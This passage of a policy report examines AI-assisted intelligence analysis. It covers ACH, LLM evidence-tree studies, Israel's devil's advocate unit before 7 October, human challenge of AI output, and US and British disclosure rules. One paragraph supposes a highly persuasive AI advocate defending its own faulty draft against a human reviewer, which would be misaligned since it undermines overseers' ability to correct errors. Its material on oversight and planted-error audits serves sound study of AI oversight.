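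The British experiment partly supports this reply. Fifteen of the 25 analysts using ACH checked how their conclusion would change if they read some of the evidence differently, but only one of the others did. This check is useful to a reviewer even if it does not make the answer more accurate. But nine analysts in the ACH group reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table, while the researchers found no such mismatch among the 16 others whose work they could compare. A reader who trusted those nine tables would have misunderstood what the analysts had relied on.

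A careful reviewer can at least notice such a mismatch, which would be hard if the analyst had written nothing down. Transparency is therefore some reason to use ACH, provided that somebody compares the table with the conclusion. But it also supports keeping any clear record of reasoning, and the Bayesian version above is just as easy to inspect.

### Models running the techniques

A language model could avoid some of the human failings in these experiments, since it does not get tired halfway through a table of 48 cells, and ordinary software can do the sums. But the ACH table for Norland contains no slips and still ranks an attack first, because the scoring rule leaves out the base rates. Counting minus signs made sense for analysts with pencil and paper, but software that can count them can also apply Bayes' rule, so there is little reason to automate the cruder method.

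The harder tasks are finding the relevant evidence and thinking of the right explanation. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues described their work as the first study of whether language models could do intelligence analysis. They used three fictional dossiers from analyst training, with 41, 111 and 50 reports. Each dossier contained a hidden plot and many irrelevant reports.

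Their system condensed each report into a short item and searched for earlier items that seemed related. It then used the model to check whether they belonged together. If so, the system joined them under a new hypothesis, building what the researchers called a dynamic evidence tree. Finally, the model wrote a narrative from the largest tree.

The full system achieved F1 scores of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.65 at picking out the relevant reports. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are only slightly higher than the 0.76, 0.74 and 0.59 or so that, on the usual definition, somebody would have scored by marking every report as relevant. The narratives were also superficial, and Yousuf and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the creativity to build a convincing case.

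That verdict is out of date because the study used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which could not always take in a whole dossier at once. Current models can read far more text. Repeating the test on them would not settle how good they are, because the dossiers are popular in training and competitions and a new model may have seen the solutions. An agency would learn more from a newly written dossier or a closed case that never became public.

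There is still little published evidence on models carrying out ACH itself. A good test could copy the British design, with one group of analysts working freely, another filling in a blank table and a third receiving a table completed by a model. Researchers should measure whether each group considered the true explanation and how accurate its probabilities were. They should also plant a few errors in the completed tables and count how many the analysts catch, because a model that produces excellent tables could still make analysts worse at noticing bad ones.

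### Is the machine's judgement good enough?

The best case for relying more on AI judgement comes from forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, public tournaments in which people and programs forecast the same questions. It is no longer plausible that software can only summarise people's judgements.

But a single win is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a tournament has 50 questions and the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or about 0.03. A 10 per cent improvement on a typical score of 0.2 is only 0.02, so luck could easily hide it or produce it. With many entrants, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. AI systems finishing near the top season after season would be much more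 persuasive.

Tournament questions also differ from most intelligence questions because they have a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer, and the relevant information is usually public. An intelligence analyst may have to judge what a foreign leader privately intends, using reports that the leader's own services may have planted. Skill at answering tournament questions probably helps with such judgments, but it may not carry over completely.

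A fair test would still compare the software with real analysts, not ideal ones. In the British experiment, the average analyst did worse than someone would have done by assigning 25 per cent to each of the four options. An agency could run its own comparison by having a model and its analysts answer the same 200 forecasting questions over a year, without showing either the other's answers. In the meantime, it seems reasonable to include the model's forecast in the average as one more opinion, as long as the analysts write down theirs first.

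William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues for much bigger changes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026), which proposes a new way of thinking about the whole craft of intelligence. He divides "software-defined intelligence" into six forms and calls for new investments and policies to make it possible. He warns that without such change, American intelligence could become obsolete before it realizes it. In *Agile Analysis* (2023), he had already argued for borrowing methods from start-ups and pointed out that commercial satellite firms led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* similarly objects to using AI merely to speed up the traditional intelligence cycle, which dates from a time when information was scarce.

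Software has an advantage over a finished document. Suppose the agency published the Norland table as a live page and then discovered that the report of a field hospital was fabricated. Once the analyst removed that row, the estimated chance of an attack would fall from 33 to 17 per cent, and every reader would see the new figure. The fabricator notice of May 2002 did not update existing assessments in this way.

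But a planted report could move the odds just as quickly. A sensible compromise would be to let the software recalculate at once but have an analyst approve any large change before readers see it. Schlickenmaier's warning about obsolescence is a reason to experiment, but not evidence that the software's judgements are accurate enough to publish without that check.

### What a mandate still buys

When analysts filled in ACH tables by hand, requiring the technique at least made them spend time comparing every item of evidence with every explanation, even if the final score was no better. A model can now fill in the same table in seconds, so a completed table no longer shows that anyone has thought about the problem.

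A mandate still produces a list of alternatives in a standard format, which helps reviewers, but it may also do harm by making a careless judgement look rigorous in a neat table. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, warns that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. A manager who counts completed tables would therefore probably not notice a problem.

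A reviewer can check whether a model is reasoning or just filling in a form by changing the evidence. If Norland had cancelled its officers' leave, the fourth row of likelihoods would become 10, 70 and 30 per cent, and the chance of an attack would rise from 33 to 87 per cent. If the model is given that version and still concludes that this is an exercise, the table had little effect on its conclusion. Changing the order of the rows should make no difference. Software can run hundreds of these tests overnight, but they show only whether the answer responds to the evidence, not whether the likelihoods are right.

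To test the analyst, a reviewer has to talk to them, and would learn more from five minutes of conversation than from another completed form. The reviewer might ask why the chance of officers being on leave before an attack is 30 per cent and not 60, and what new report would change the analyst's mind. An analyst who has merely accepted the table will struggle to answer. An analyst could rehearse with the model beforehand, but would then have to learn the argument, which is much of what the agency wants.

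Agencies would do better to stop requiring any particular table and ask for records that are harder to fake and easier to check later. Analysts could record their own dated probability before seeing the model's, name the best alternative they rejected, and identify the piece of evidence that would most change their view. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and in an emergency the probability alone would be enough. The agency could then compare the probabilities with what happened to learn which analysts, models and techniques to trust.

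## Israel's devil's advocate unit and proposals for mandatory human challenge

Since 1974, Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, has had a unit assigned to argue against its assessments. In September 2023 the head of that unit disputed the prevailing view of Hamas four times, but Hamas's attack on 7 October still surprised Israel. Several scholars now propose a similar duty to challenge AI-assisted assessments, so it matters why the Israeli unit made so little difference.

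### The reform that survived 1973

Before the Yom Kippur War, Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, judged that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to offset Israel's air force. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. A few days earlier, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, had written a paper saying that an Egyptian exercise beside the Suez Canal might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass it on.

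The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that Aman's dominance over national assessments was a primary cause of the failure. According to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, its main recommendations were that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser from outside the military, that the foreign ministry and the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) do more analysis of their own, and that Aman concentrate on military questions. Most of these changes did not last. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad during the war, later blamed Aman's refusal to change and rivalry among ministers, who did not want the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence.

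A smaller reform did last. According to the magazine Al Majalla, Aman set up a control department in 1974, on the recommendation of an investigating commission, to check and contradict its other branches' conclusions. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. Aman probably found the department much easier to accept than the commission's other ideas, because it left Aman in charge of the national assessment.

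Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, described the unit's powers in 2007. Its officers criticise the division's products and write papers that argue the opposite. They can also examine dangerous developments that nobody else thinks likely. Their memos go directly to the head of Aman and the main decision-makers, so a superior could no longer keep a warning like Siman-Tov's from reaching them. Kuperwasser did not mention any power to delay an assessment or demand a written answer.

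### Four warnings in a week

The unit's head, whom the press has not named, described his warnings in a letter of 3 December 2023. Channel 12 reported on the letter, and The Times of Israel relayed that report in *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had argued that Hamas would soon "launch a confrontation" because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent notes to decision-makers across the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual intelligence conference on 26 September and in a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

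This is the officer's own account, written after events had proved him right. But he gave dates and said that the notes went to many readers, any of whom could have contradicted him. The army's internal review, published in part in early 2025, is consistent with his account. In Roll's summary, Aman believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Contrary evidence was available up to hours before the attack, but officers did not use it to question those beliefs. In mid-2025 the government was still reluctant to form an official commission, which could have established who read the notes and what they thought of them.

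Other people gave warnings without being assigned to do so, and had no more success. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The sergeant told senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Bar (2024), in *7 October*, the unit's own commander had warned in a letter circulated two weeks before the attack that the error of 1973 could recur, and had asked for more vigilance.

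### Why so little changed

The head of the unit could reach every important reader with its notes, but nobody had to answer them, so readers who disagreed could ignore them. As with the CIA's meeting about Curveball, the organisation heard the objection and then carried on. Shapira, an Israeli reserve colonel, seems to have this gap in mind in *Early Warning Revisited*. Shapira wants a type of warning that looks specifically for changes that undermine the country's assumptions, and thinks it requires a partnership between intelligence officers and commanders.

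The warning was also general. A "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire or riots at the border fence, and the officer's account mentions no date or method. An officer who took seriously both the method described by the sergeant and the motive described by the head of the unit would have had a much stronger reason to reinforce the border than either warning provided alone.

Aman was not the only institution that held the mistaken view. Roll writes that much of it originated with Israel's political leaders, who had built their Palestinian strategy on the belief that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war. The unit was therefore disputing its own readers' policy. The belief also affected what intelligence Israel collected. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of Southern Command complained that Unit 8200 was devoting too little effort to Gaza, and nobody fixed the problem.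 Because Gaza was a low priority, Israel collected less intelligence about Hamas, which made the belief harder to disprove.

Some insiders think little has changed since. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of Aman's reservists complained to the State Comptroller that the organisation still stifled dissent. These are allegations, but the signatories include lieutenant colonels.

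### Assigned and sincere dissent

People may also discount an objection because making it is somebody's job. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups where one member sincerely disagreed with the majority to groups where one member played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the role-play did, including one in which the group knew the advocate really held the view. In a related experiment, they found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

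This could help explain the Israeli case, because the head of the unit apparently believed his warning, but his job required him to give such warnings. Still, the participants were not intelligence officers with careers at stake, and the sergeant's evident sincerity did not help. Charles Schwenk, however, reviewed earlier experiments in 1990 and found that assigned dissent led to better decisions than relying on an unchallenged expert. An agency that cannot count on sincere dissenters still seems better off with an assigned one than with none.

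Readers also have a statistical reason to discount a unit that always objects. Suppose that 10 of 100 assessments contain a serious error. If the unit has to object to all 100, the mere fact that it has objected to an assessment leaves the chance of an error at 10 per cent. If it instead objects to 60 per cent of the faulty assessments and 10 per cent of the sound ones, it will make six justified objections and nine mistaken ones, so an objection raises the chance of an error to 40 per cent. Challengers should therefore be free to report that they tried to refute an assessment and failed.

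The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge the Israeli unit on one case. Its readers had some excuse for ignoring four warnings in a week if it had predicted a confrontation every autumn, but much less if it had rarely done so. Its successes are also harder to see than its failures, because the press does not report it when an analyst corrects a draft after reading one of the unit's memos.

### Proposals for AI-assisted analysis

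Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor at the University of Tokyo, wants Australia to build a challenge function into its net assessment work, which compares the strengths of rival states. In his brief for the project led by Erskine, he says this function should focus on AI-enabled intelligence analysis and on how people and software work together. He also wants agencies to question AI output routinely in normal times. This seems right, because an analyst who has accepted AI summaries for a year is unlikely to start doubting them in a crisis.

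Heng's main model is the British Ministry of Defence's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which has existed since 2022. It uses red teams and war games to test assumptions, and exchanges criticism with other parts of government. When an assessment is red-teamed, people outside the drafting team try to show that it is wrong. (Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make the software misbehave.) A team given the forecast that Norland would hold an exercise at Port Asker would assume that the forecast was false and look for the most likely reason. It might find that both reports of ammunition trains came from one railway clerk, or ask what the analyst would expect to see before an attack.

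Heng also suggests treating a model's output as the work of another analyst, which colleagues can question in the usual way. He acknowledges that this could backfire, since people may place more trust in software that seems human. It is also hard to decide where to place the challengers, because an isolated team is easy to ignore, but one that works too closely with the drafters may come to share their views. Aman's unit had unusually good access to senior readers, so isolation does not explain its failure in 2023.

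A challenge can also make an assessment worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The CIA then revised its estimates, and Heng treats the exercise as a precedent for competition between assessments. But Team B overestimated several Soviet programmes, including how many Backfire bombers Moscow would build. Team B had more influence than Aman's unit had in 2023, partly because its conclusions suited powerful people in Washington. An agency should therefore judge its challengers by whether they are right, as well as by how often they change an assessment.

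Debora Pfaff proposes that American agencies emphasise or enforce mandates for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. She also proposes using several AI models alongside human judgement, so that analysts do not all reach the same answer. For example, one vendor's model could write a draft and another's could criticise it.

Using several models may provide less variety than it appears to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model is still worth consulting because it costs little and sometimes disagrees, but its agreement is weak evidence and analysts should not count it as corroboration.

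Martin's description of decision-makers delegating their sense-making to an intelligence service helps show what a human challenger should protect. On this view, an analyst who asks a model what a troop movement means delegates that sense-making a second time, usually without the decision-makers' knowledge.

On this view, it seems reasonable for analysts to give AI tasks whose results someone can check against an original, such as translation, and to judge for themselves what the material means. But sorting also affects that judgement. A model that cuts a thousand reports to twenty largely determines what the analyst can interpret, so a challenger should look at some of the other 980.

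### How well people check machines

All of these proposals assume that people can find a machine's mistakes when told to look. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could therefore make a cautious analyst overconfident in AI. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence about trained analysts.

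Training does not solve the problem among professionals either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their average score was about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. Heng's emphasis on education may still be sensible, but this result suggests an agency should test its analysts after a course instead of assuming the course worked.

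Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing a draft. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI-drafted replies. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Intelligence reviewers usually have more time than a doctor answering messages, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But reviewers may also become less watchful when they read many good drafts before seeing a bad one.

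Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In 2022 he concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. Having a person oversee a faulty system can also make the system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto that person. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then review their case. An intelligence agency could not publish much of this evidence, but it could show it to an inspector or a parliamentary committee.

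Green's criticism is a strong objection to rules that only require a "human in the loop". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that military AI moves parts of judgement into the system without formally replacing the person who decides. But the criticism does not rule out human challenge, because even a reviewer who misses two-thirds of errors catches the rest, and an agency can measure that rate and try to improve it.

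### Letting a machine object

Software might make a better devil's advocate than a junior officer in one respect, because it has no career to lose. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has a programme called REASON that aims to develop software to comment on analysts' draft reports, pointing out overlooked evidence and weak reasoning.

Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When the AI presented counterarguments, members found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, especially those in the minority. The researchers did not show that the groups made better decisions. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had found some evidence of better decisions in an experiment where an advocate that argued against an AI's recommendation showed potential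 for helping groups judge when to rely on the AI.

An AI advocate may be too persuasive. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A model with these skills could persuade a general to take a sound objection seriously. It could just as easily talk an analyst out of a correct judgement, or defend its own faulty draft against a human reviewer who had the better case but argued it badly.

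One way to limit this is to have the model list only the reports that the draft omits and the assumptions that it relies on, with a reference for each, and leave the argument to people. An analyst can check whether a cited report exists and what it contains, however well or badly the model writes.

### What review adds and what it costs

Suppose an agency has 100 AI-assisted drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. A reviewer who spends three hours on each draft and catches 60 per cent of the errors would find six, miss four and take 300 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

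If a second reviewer has the same success rate and the two make independent mistakes, the second will catch, on average, 60 per cent of the four remaining errors, or 2.4. Together they will find an average of 84 per cent of the errors (1 − 0.4²).

The reviewers may not be independent, however. Suppose neither can see three of the ten errors because both read the same AI summary, which left out some reports. Each can catch six of the other seven, which is still a success rate of 60 per cent. But the first reviewer now leaves only one error that the second could find, and the second has a six in seven chance of finding it.

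| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total hours | Hours per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 4 | 300 | 50 |
| Two independent reviewers | 8.4 | 1.6 | 600 | 125 |
| Two reviewers with a shared blind spot | 6.9 | 3.1 | 600 | 350 |

The shared blind spot nearly triples the time the second reviewer spends per error found. If the second reviewer read the original reports instead of the summary, each draft would take longer to review, but the time per error found might well be lower. Choosing someone from another office would also help. Roll's account suggests that Israeli agencies shared a blind spot in 2023, since they had much the same mistaken picture of Hamas, and that adding reviewers with the same picture would have helped little.

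A success rate of 60 per cent is also high compared with Biro's results, where at most seven of the 20 doctors caught any given error. At 30 per cent, one reviewer would catch three errors out of ten and two independent reviewers would catch about five.

No agency could review every draft this thoroughly. An agency that assigned two reviewers to each of the 20 most consequential drafts out of 100 would need 120 hours of review, which is manageable. The other 80 would get only ordinary editing, and some of their errors would reach readers.

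The three hours may not last, either. In their brief for the same project, Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, warn that deference to machines can become part of an organisation's procedures. Managers might, for example, reduce the time for checking particular predictions. Staff could then come to see the checks as redundant, or the new procedures could rule them out. Even a sceptical analyst would then have no time to check the predictions.

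Such a decline would be hard to notice. Suppose managers cut each review to one hour and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60 to 30 per cent. For every ten errors in the drafts, reviewers will report three instead of six, even though the drafts are no better than before. Managers may conclude that the model has improved and cut the review time again.

The remedy is to plant known errors in copies of drafts, much as airport security services add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true success rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If the rate drops after managers shorten reviews, the agency will know that reviewers are missing more errors, rather than that the drafts have improved. Someone must remove the planted errors before a report is released. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a missing caveat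 or two reports from one source treated as independent, because a misspelt capital city would test the wrong skill.

### What a workable rule would specify

A rule requiring only that people challenge AI-assisted assessments is too vague. The version below would be specific enough for an inspector to check compliance.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which products need a challenge? | Any that could inform a decision to use force, and a random tenth of other products that AI helped to research or draft |
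| Who challenges? | Someone outside the drafting team whose promotion does not depend on its managers |
| What can the challenger see? | The original reports, the model's log and earlier products on the subject, with a right to question the drafter |
| What does the drafter owe? | A written reply to each objection before publication, either accepting it or giving the evidence against it |
| Who sees an unresolved dissent? | The official who approves the product, who must record a decision, and every reader, in a short note beside the disputed judgement |

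Aman's unit was already independent of the drafters and had access to senior readers, so the largest change is the duty to reply. Under that rule, Aman's research division would have had to explain in writing why a deal between Israel and Saudi Arabia would not provoke Hamas. It would probably have answered that Hamas was deterred. Someone could then have asked what evidence supported that answer and whether the sergeant's report counted against it. The rule might not have prevented the surprise, but it would have made the objection harder to ignore.

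The US State Department has long had a similar procedure, the Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can criticize policy. The department's policy planners are supposed to send a substantive reply. In July 2021 about two dozen officials used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They received a reply, but Kabul fell a month after the warning. Requiring a reply does not ensure that leaders will act in time.

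Showing the dissent to readers also has limits. The 2002 estimate on Iraq included the State Department intelligence bureau's objections to the judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme, and the war went ahead. Readers will also stop noticing dissents if every product carries one. The note should therefore be short and appear only when a disagreement would change a key judgement. The approving official's recorded decision matters more, because an inspector can later examine who made it and why.

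Access to the original reports will be the hardest thing for an agency to provide. A challenger without it would be in the position of Brian Jones, who could not see the report his superiors were relying on. For the most restricted sources, the agency could clear a few challengers in advance, though this would sacrifice some secrecy. Letting them see only the summary would be safer, but would reproduce the shared blind spot.

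The rule also needs a version for emergencies. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's project, recommends regular red-team exercises to find the weaknesses that AI introduces into military decision-making. But he describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient safeguards slow a state's decisions and so weaken deterrence. In a missile crisis, the challenger might get fifteen minutes and one question, such as what the agency would expect to see if the assessment were wrong. A full review could follow the next day, and any correction could go to everyone who received the original assessment.

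Managers will be tempted to call ordinary deadlines emergencies. The agency could set a minimum review time that only a named senior official may waive, and log every waiver with the reason for it. An inspector could then count the waivers, and a rising number would indicate the kind of erosion that Erskine and Davis describe.

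## Telling decision-makers that AI was used: a British study and American rules

Reviewers will miss some errors in AI-assisted assessments, so several officials and researchers have proposed also warning readers that AI was used. In October 2024 the United States barred its agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI without such a warning. It rescinded the memorandum behind that rule in June 2026. A British study offers some evidence on what senior readers do when they learn that AI contributed to a report.

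### Sixteen officials and an invented system

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. Hughes, Carter and colleagues carried out the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it.

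Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials talked through an invented threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the made-up output of a classifier, software that sorts material into categories. A classifier might label a group of social media accounts as the work of a foreign state.

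The officials questioned this intelligence much harder than they normally question other sources. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted open or secret reporting to corroborate its output. They were generally more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. They would have used the output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action.

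This distinction between events and causes is sensible, because somebody can usually check a detection against another source, but it is easy to lose in a written assessment. In the earlier Norland example, the sentence reporting ammunition trains looks much like the one predicting an exercise, although a model supplied the explanation in the second.

Technical detail helped some of the officials but left others unable to join parts of the discussion. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and where agencies had used it before. Those who understood the answers led the conversation. One participant, who knew little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real crisis, that person might know the most about the country concerned.

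These results come from one scenario and a small group of officials. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The officials were also reacting to a classifier, and a language model's fluent summary might have made them less wary.

### What the study recommended

One interviewee thought that a report had gone wrong if it required any skill to interpret. Hughes and colleagues therefore want analysts to simplify the technical information at each stage. An analyst might start with error rates, precision, recall and the origin of the training data, reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then reduce those to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence both the statement of analytical confidence and the accompanying choice of words from the Probability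 Yardstick, Britain's standard scale of terms such as "likely".

Suppose that a classifier's precision in three past crises was 92, 90 and 55 per cent. Its average of 79 per cent looks respectable, but its results are inconsistent, so the analyst should give it a low or middling rating. The minister would then see a more cautious judgement but would not know whether the caution came from doubts about the software or about the foreign government. The study proposes presenting the information in layers, with a main text that anyone could read and a technical annex available on request for those who wanted the figures.

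The researchers oppose labelling every use of AI. If software only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could distract the reader, and one interviewee feared that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. In other cases, an error in the AI's output could invalidate the whole assessment. The researchers recommend that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post that Britain created in response to the Butler review, issue guidance on when to disclose AI use and on standard wording for caveats.

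The researchers also recommend a review of what training analysts need, introductory briefings for decision-makers, and short optional briefings by experts just before important meetings. The optional briefings would be cheap, but the busiest officials could skip them. The researchers expect that these briefings may become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. That seems too optimistic, since people can grow comfortable with a tool without learning how often it is wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much.

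The most expensive recommendation is a formal accreditation programme. Central bodies would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and records of bias, and each agency would test whether a system suited its own problem. At the time, British agencies had detailed policies on AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for it. Several officials asked for an authoritative statement of a model's strengths and weaknesses, which accreditation would give them. However, an agency would have to repeat some tests whenever the vendor updated the model.

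The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a joint foreword but did not commit their organisations to any of its recommendations.

### The American framework of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set the aim of using powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards" (White House, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. It applied to AI in national security systems, roughly the government's systems for intelligence and military work.

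The framework listed nine prohibited uses of AI. Several prohibitions protected individuals, including a ban on tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Another barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained people supervised it. The list also included a rule on nuclear weapons, which this report covers later with the proposals on war.

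The rule for intelligence analysis barred agencies from using AI to issue reports or assessments "based solely on AI outputs" unless the warnings attached were good enough for a reader to realise this. It allowed agencies to issue analysis that no person had worked on, as long as they told the reader. The list of prohibited uses also covered only those with the "intent or purpose" of doing what it prohibited, so an office that forgot the warning could have argued that it had no such intent.

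An agency that gave a warning still had to follow the framework's other rules. A second category, high-impact uses, required extra safeguards. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact if AI was the "sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis". The category also included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. A model's assessment that became a main reason for an air strike would probably have met that definition, even if an analyst had edited it heavily.

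Suppose an agency wanted a model to send out a daily digest on Norland without an analyst's involvement. The agency would have had to write down the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the system could fail, and then test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, an official who had not helped develop the system would have evaluated it. The agency would also have had to train operators, counter automation bias and keep monitoring the results. If it could not see the vendor's training data, it would have had to obtain a description of the data, which would have met part of Sarah Logan's concern about opaque models.

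An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year at a time, but there was no procedure for waiving the prohibitions. One permitted reason was that a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", a phrase that can be read broadly. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the White House within three days. The intelligence community also had to publish the number of waivers every year.

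### What "solely" leaves out

ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, followed in January 2025 and set a lower threshold for telling readers that AI was used. It requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may withhold the notice to protect operations, security, or intelligence sources and methods.

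The difference between the two thresholds is large in practice.

| How AI contributed | Warning under the 2024 framework | Notice under ICD 505, if no exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| A model issues a digest that nobody edits | Yes | Yes |
| A model writes an assessment and an analyst changes one line | Arguable | Yes |
| An analyst writes every word after reading only a model's summaries | Probably not | Probably |
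| An analyst reads 20 reports, one of them in machine translation | No | Only if the translation matters to the judgement |
| An analyst writes the assessment and a model corrects the spelling | No | No |

The one-line edit shows the weakness of "solely". Suppose a model writes that Norland "will hold" an exercise and the analyst inserts "likely". The analyst has added no evidence, so the assessment arguably still rests on AI alone. But the agency could reply that a person judged the odds, which are a central part of any forecast. A busy office would have good reason to prefer that reply, because the edit would let it avoid the warning and perhaps the presumption that the use was high-impact.

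The word "based" is unclear too. When a model summarizes reports from human agents, the text is entirely AI output, but the information came from people. If an agency counted those people as part of the basis, hardly any summary would need a warning.

The rule would also not have covered the invented football match in Birmingham, because the police document was not based solely on AI. Its readers still needed to know where the claim about the match came from.

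ICD 505 would be better if it explained "substantially". Hughes and colleagues' point about errors that invalidate an assessment suggests asking whether any key judgement would change if the AI's contribution turned out to be wrong. An analyst could answer that in a minute or two for each judgement, and a reviewer could compare the answer with the log.

A test of this kind would also keep the label informative. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 products a year, AI helps with 900, and a key judgement depends on unchecked AI output in 50 of those. If the agency labels all 900, a labelled product has a 6 per cent chance (50/900) of being one of the 50. If analysts instead apply the test and label 40 of the 50, but wrongly label 20 others, the chance is 67 per cent (40/60). Ten risky products would still go out unlabelled, so managers would need to check a sample of the products without labels.

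### What NSPM-11 rescinded

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

The memorandum does not name the framework or define "associated guidance". But the framework's text states that it fulfils section 4.2 of NSM-25, and ODNI called it a companion to NSM-25. It is hard to see what the phrase covers if not the framework. The prohibitions, the high-impact category and its safeguards therefore almost certainly ended as government-wide rules on 5 June.

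Some of the prohibited conduct, such as unlawful suppression of speech, is already illegal. NSPM-11 also bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it has no equivalent of the rule on warning readers.

The status of ICD 505 is less clear. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, issued it under the National Security Act and other laws, and NSPM-11 does not mention it. ODNI under the Trump administration had already made technical amendments to the directive to reflect the president's January 2025 orders, and left its references to NSM-25 in place. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies once new guidance is out, which suggests existing policies stay in force until then. The duty to notify recipients does not depend on NSM-25, so it probably still applies.

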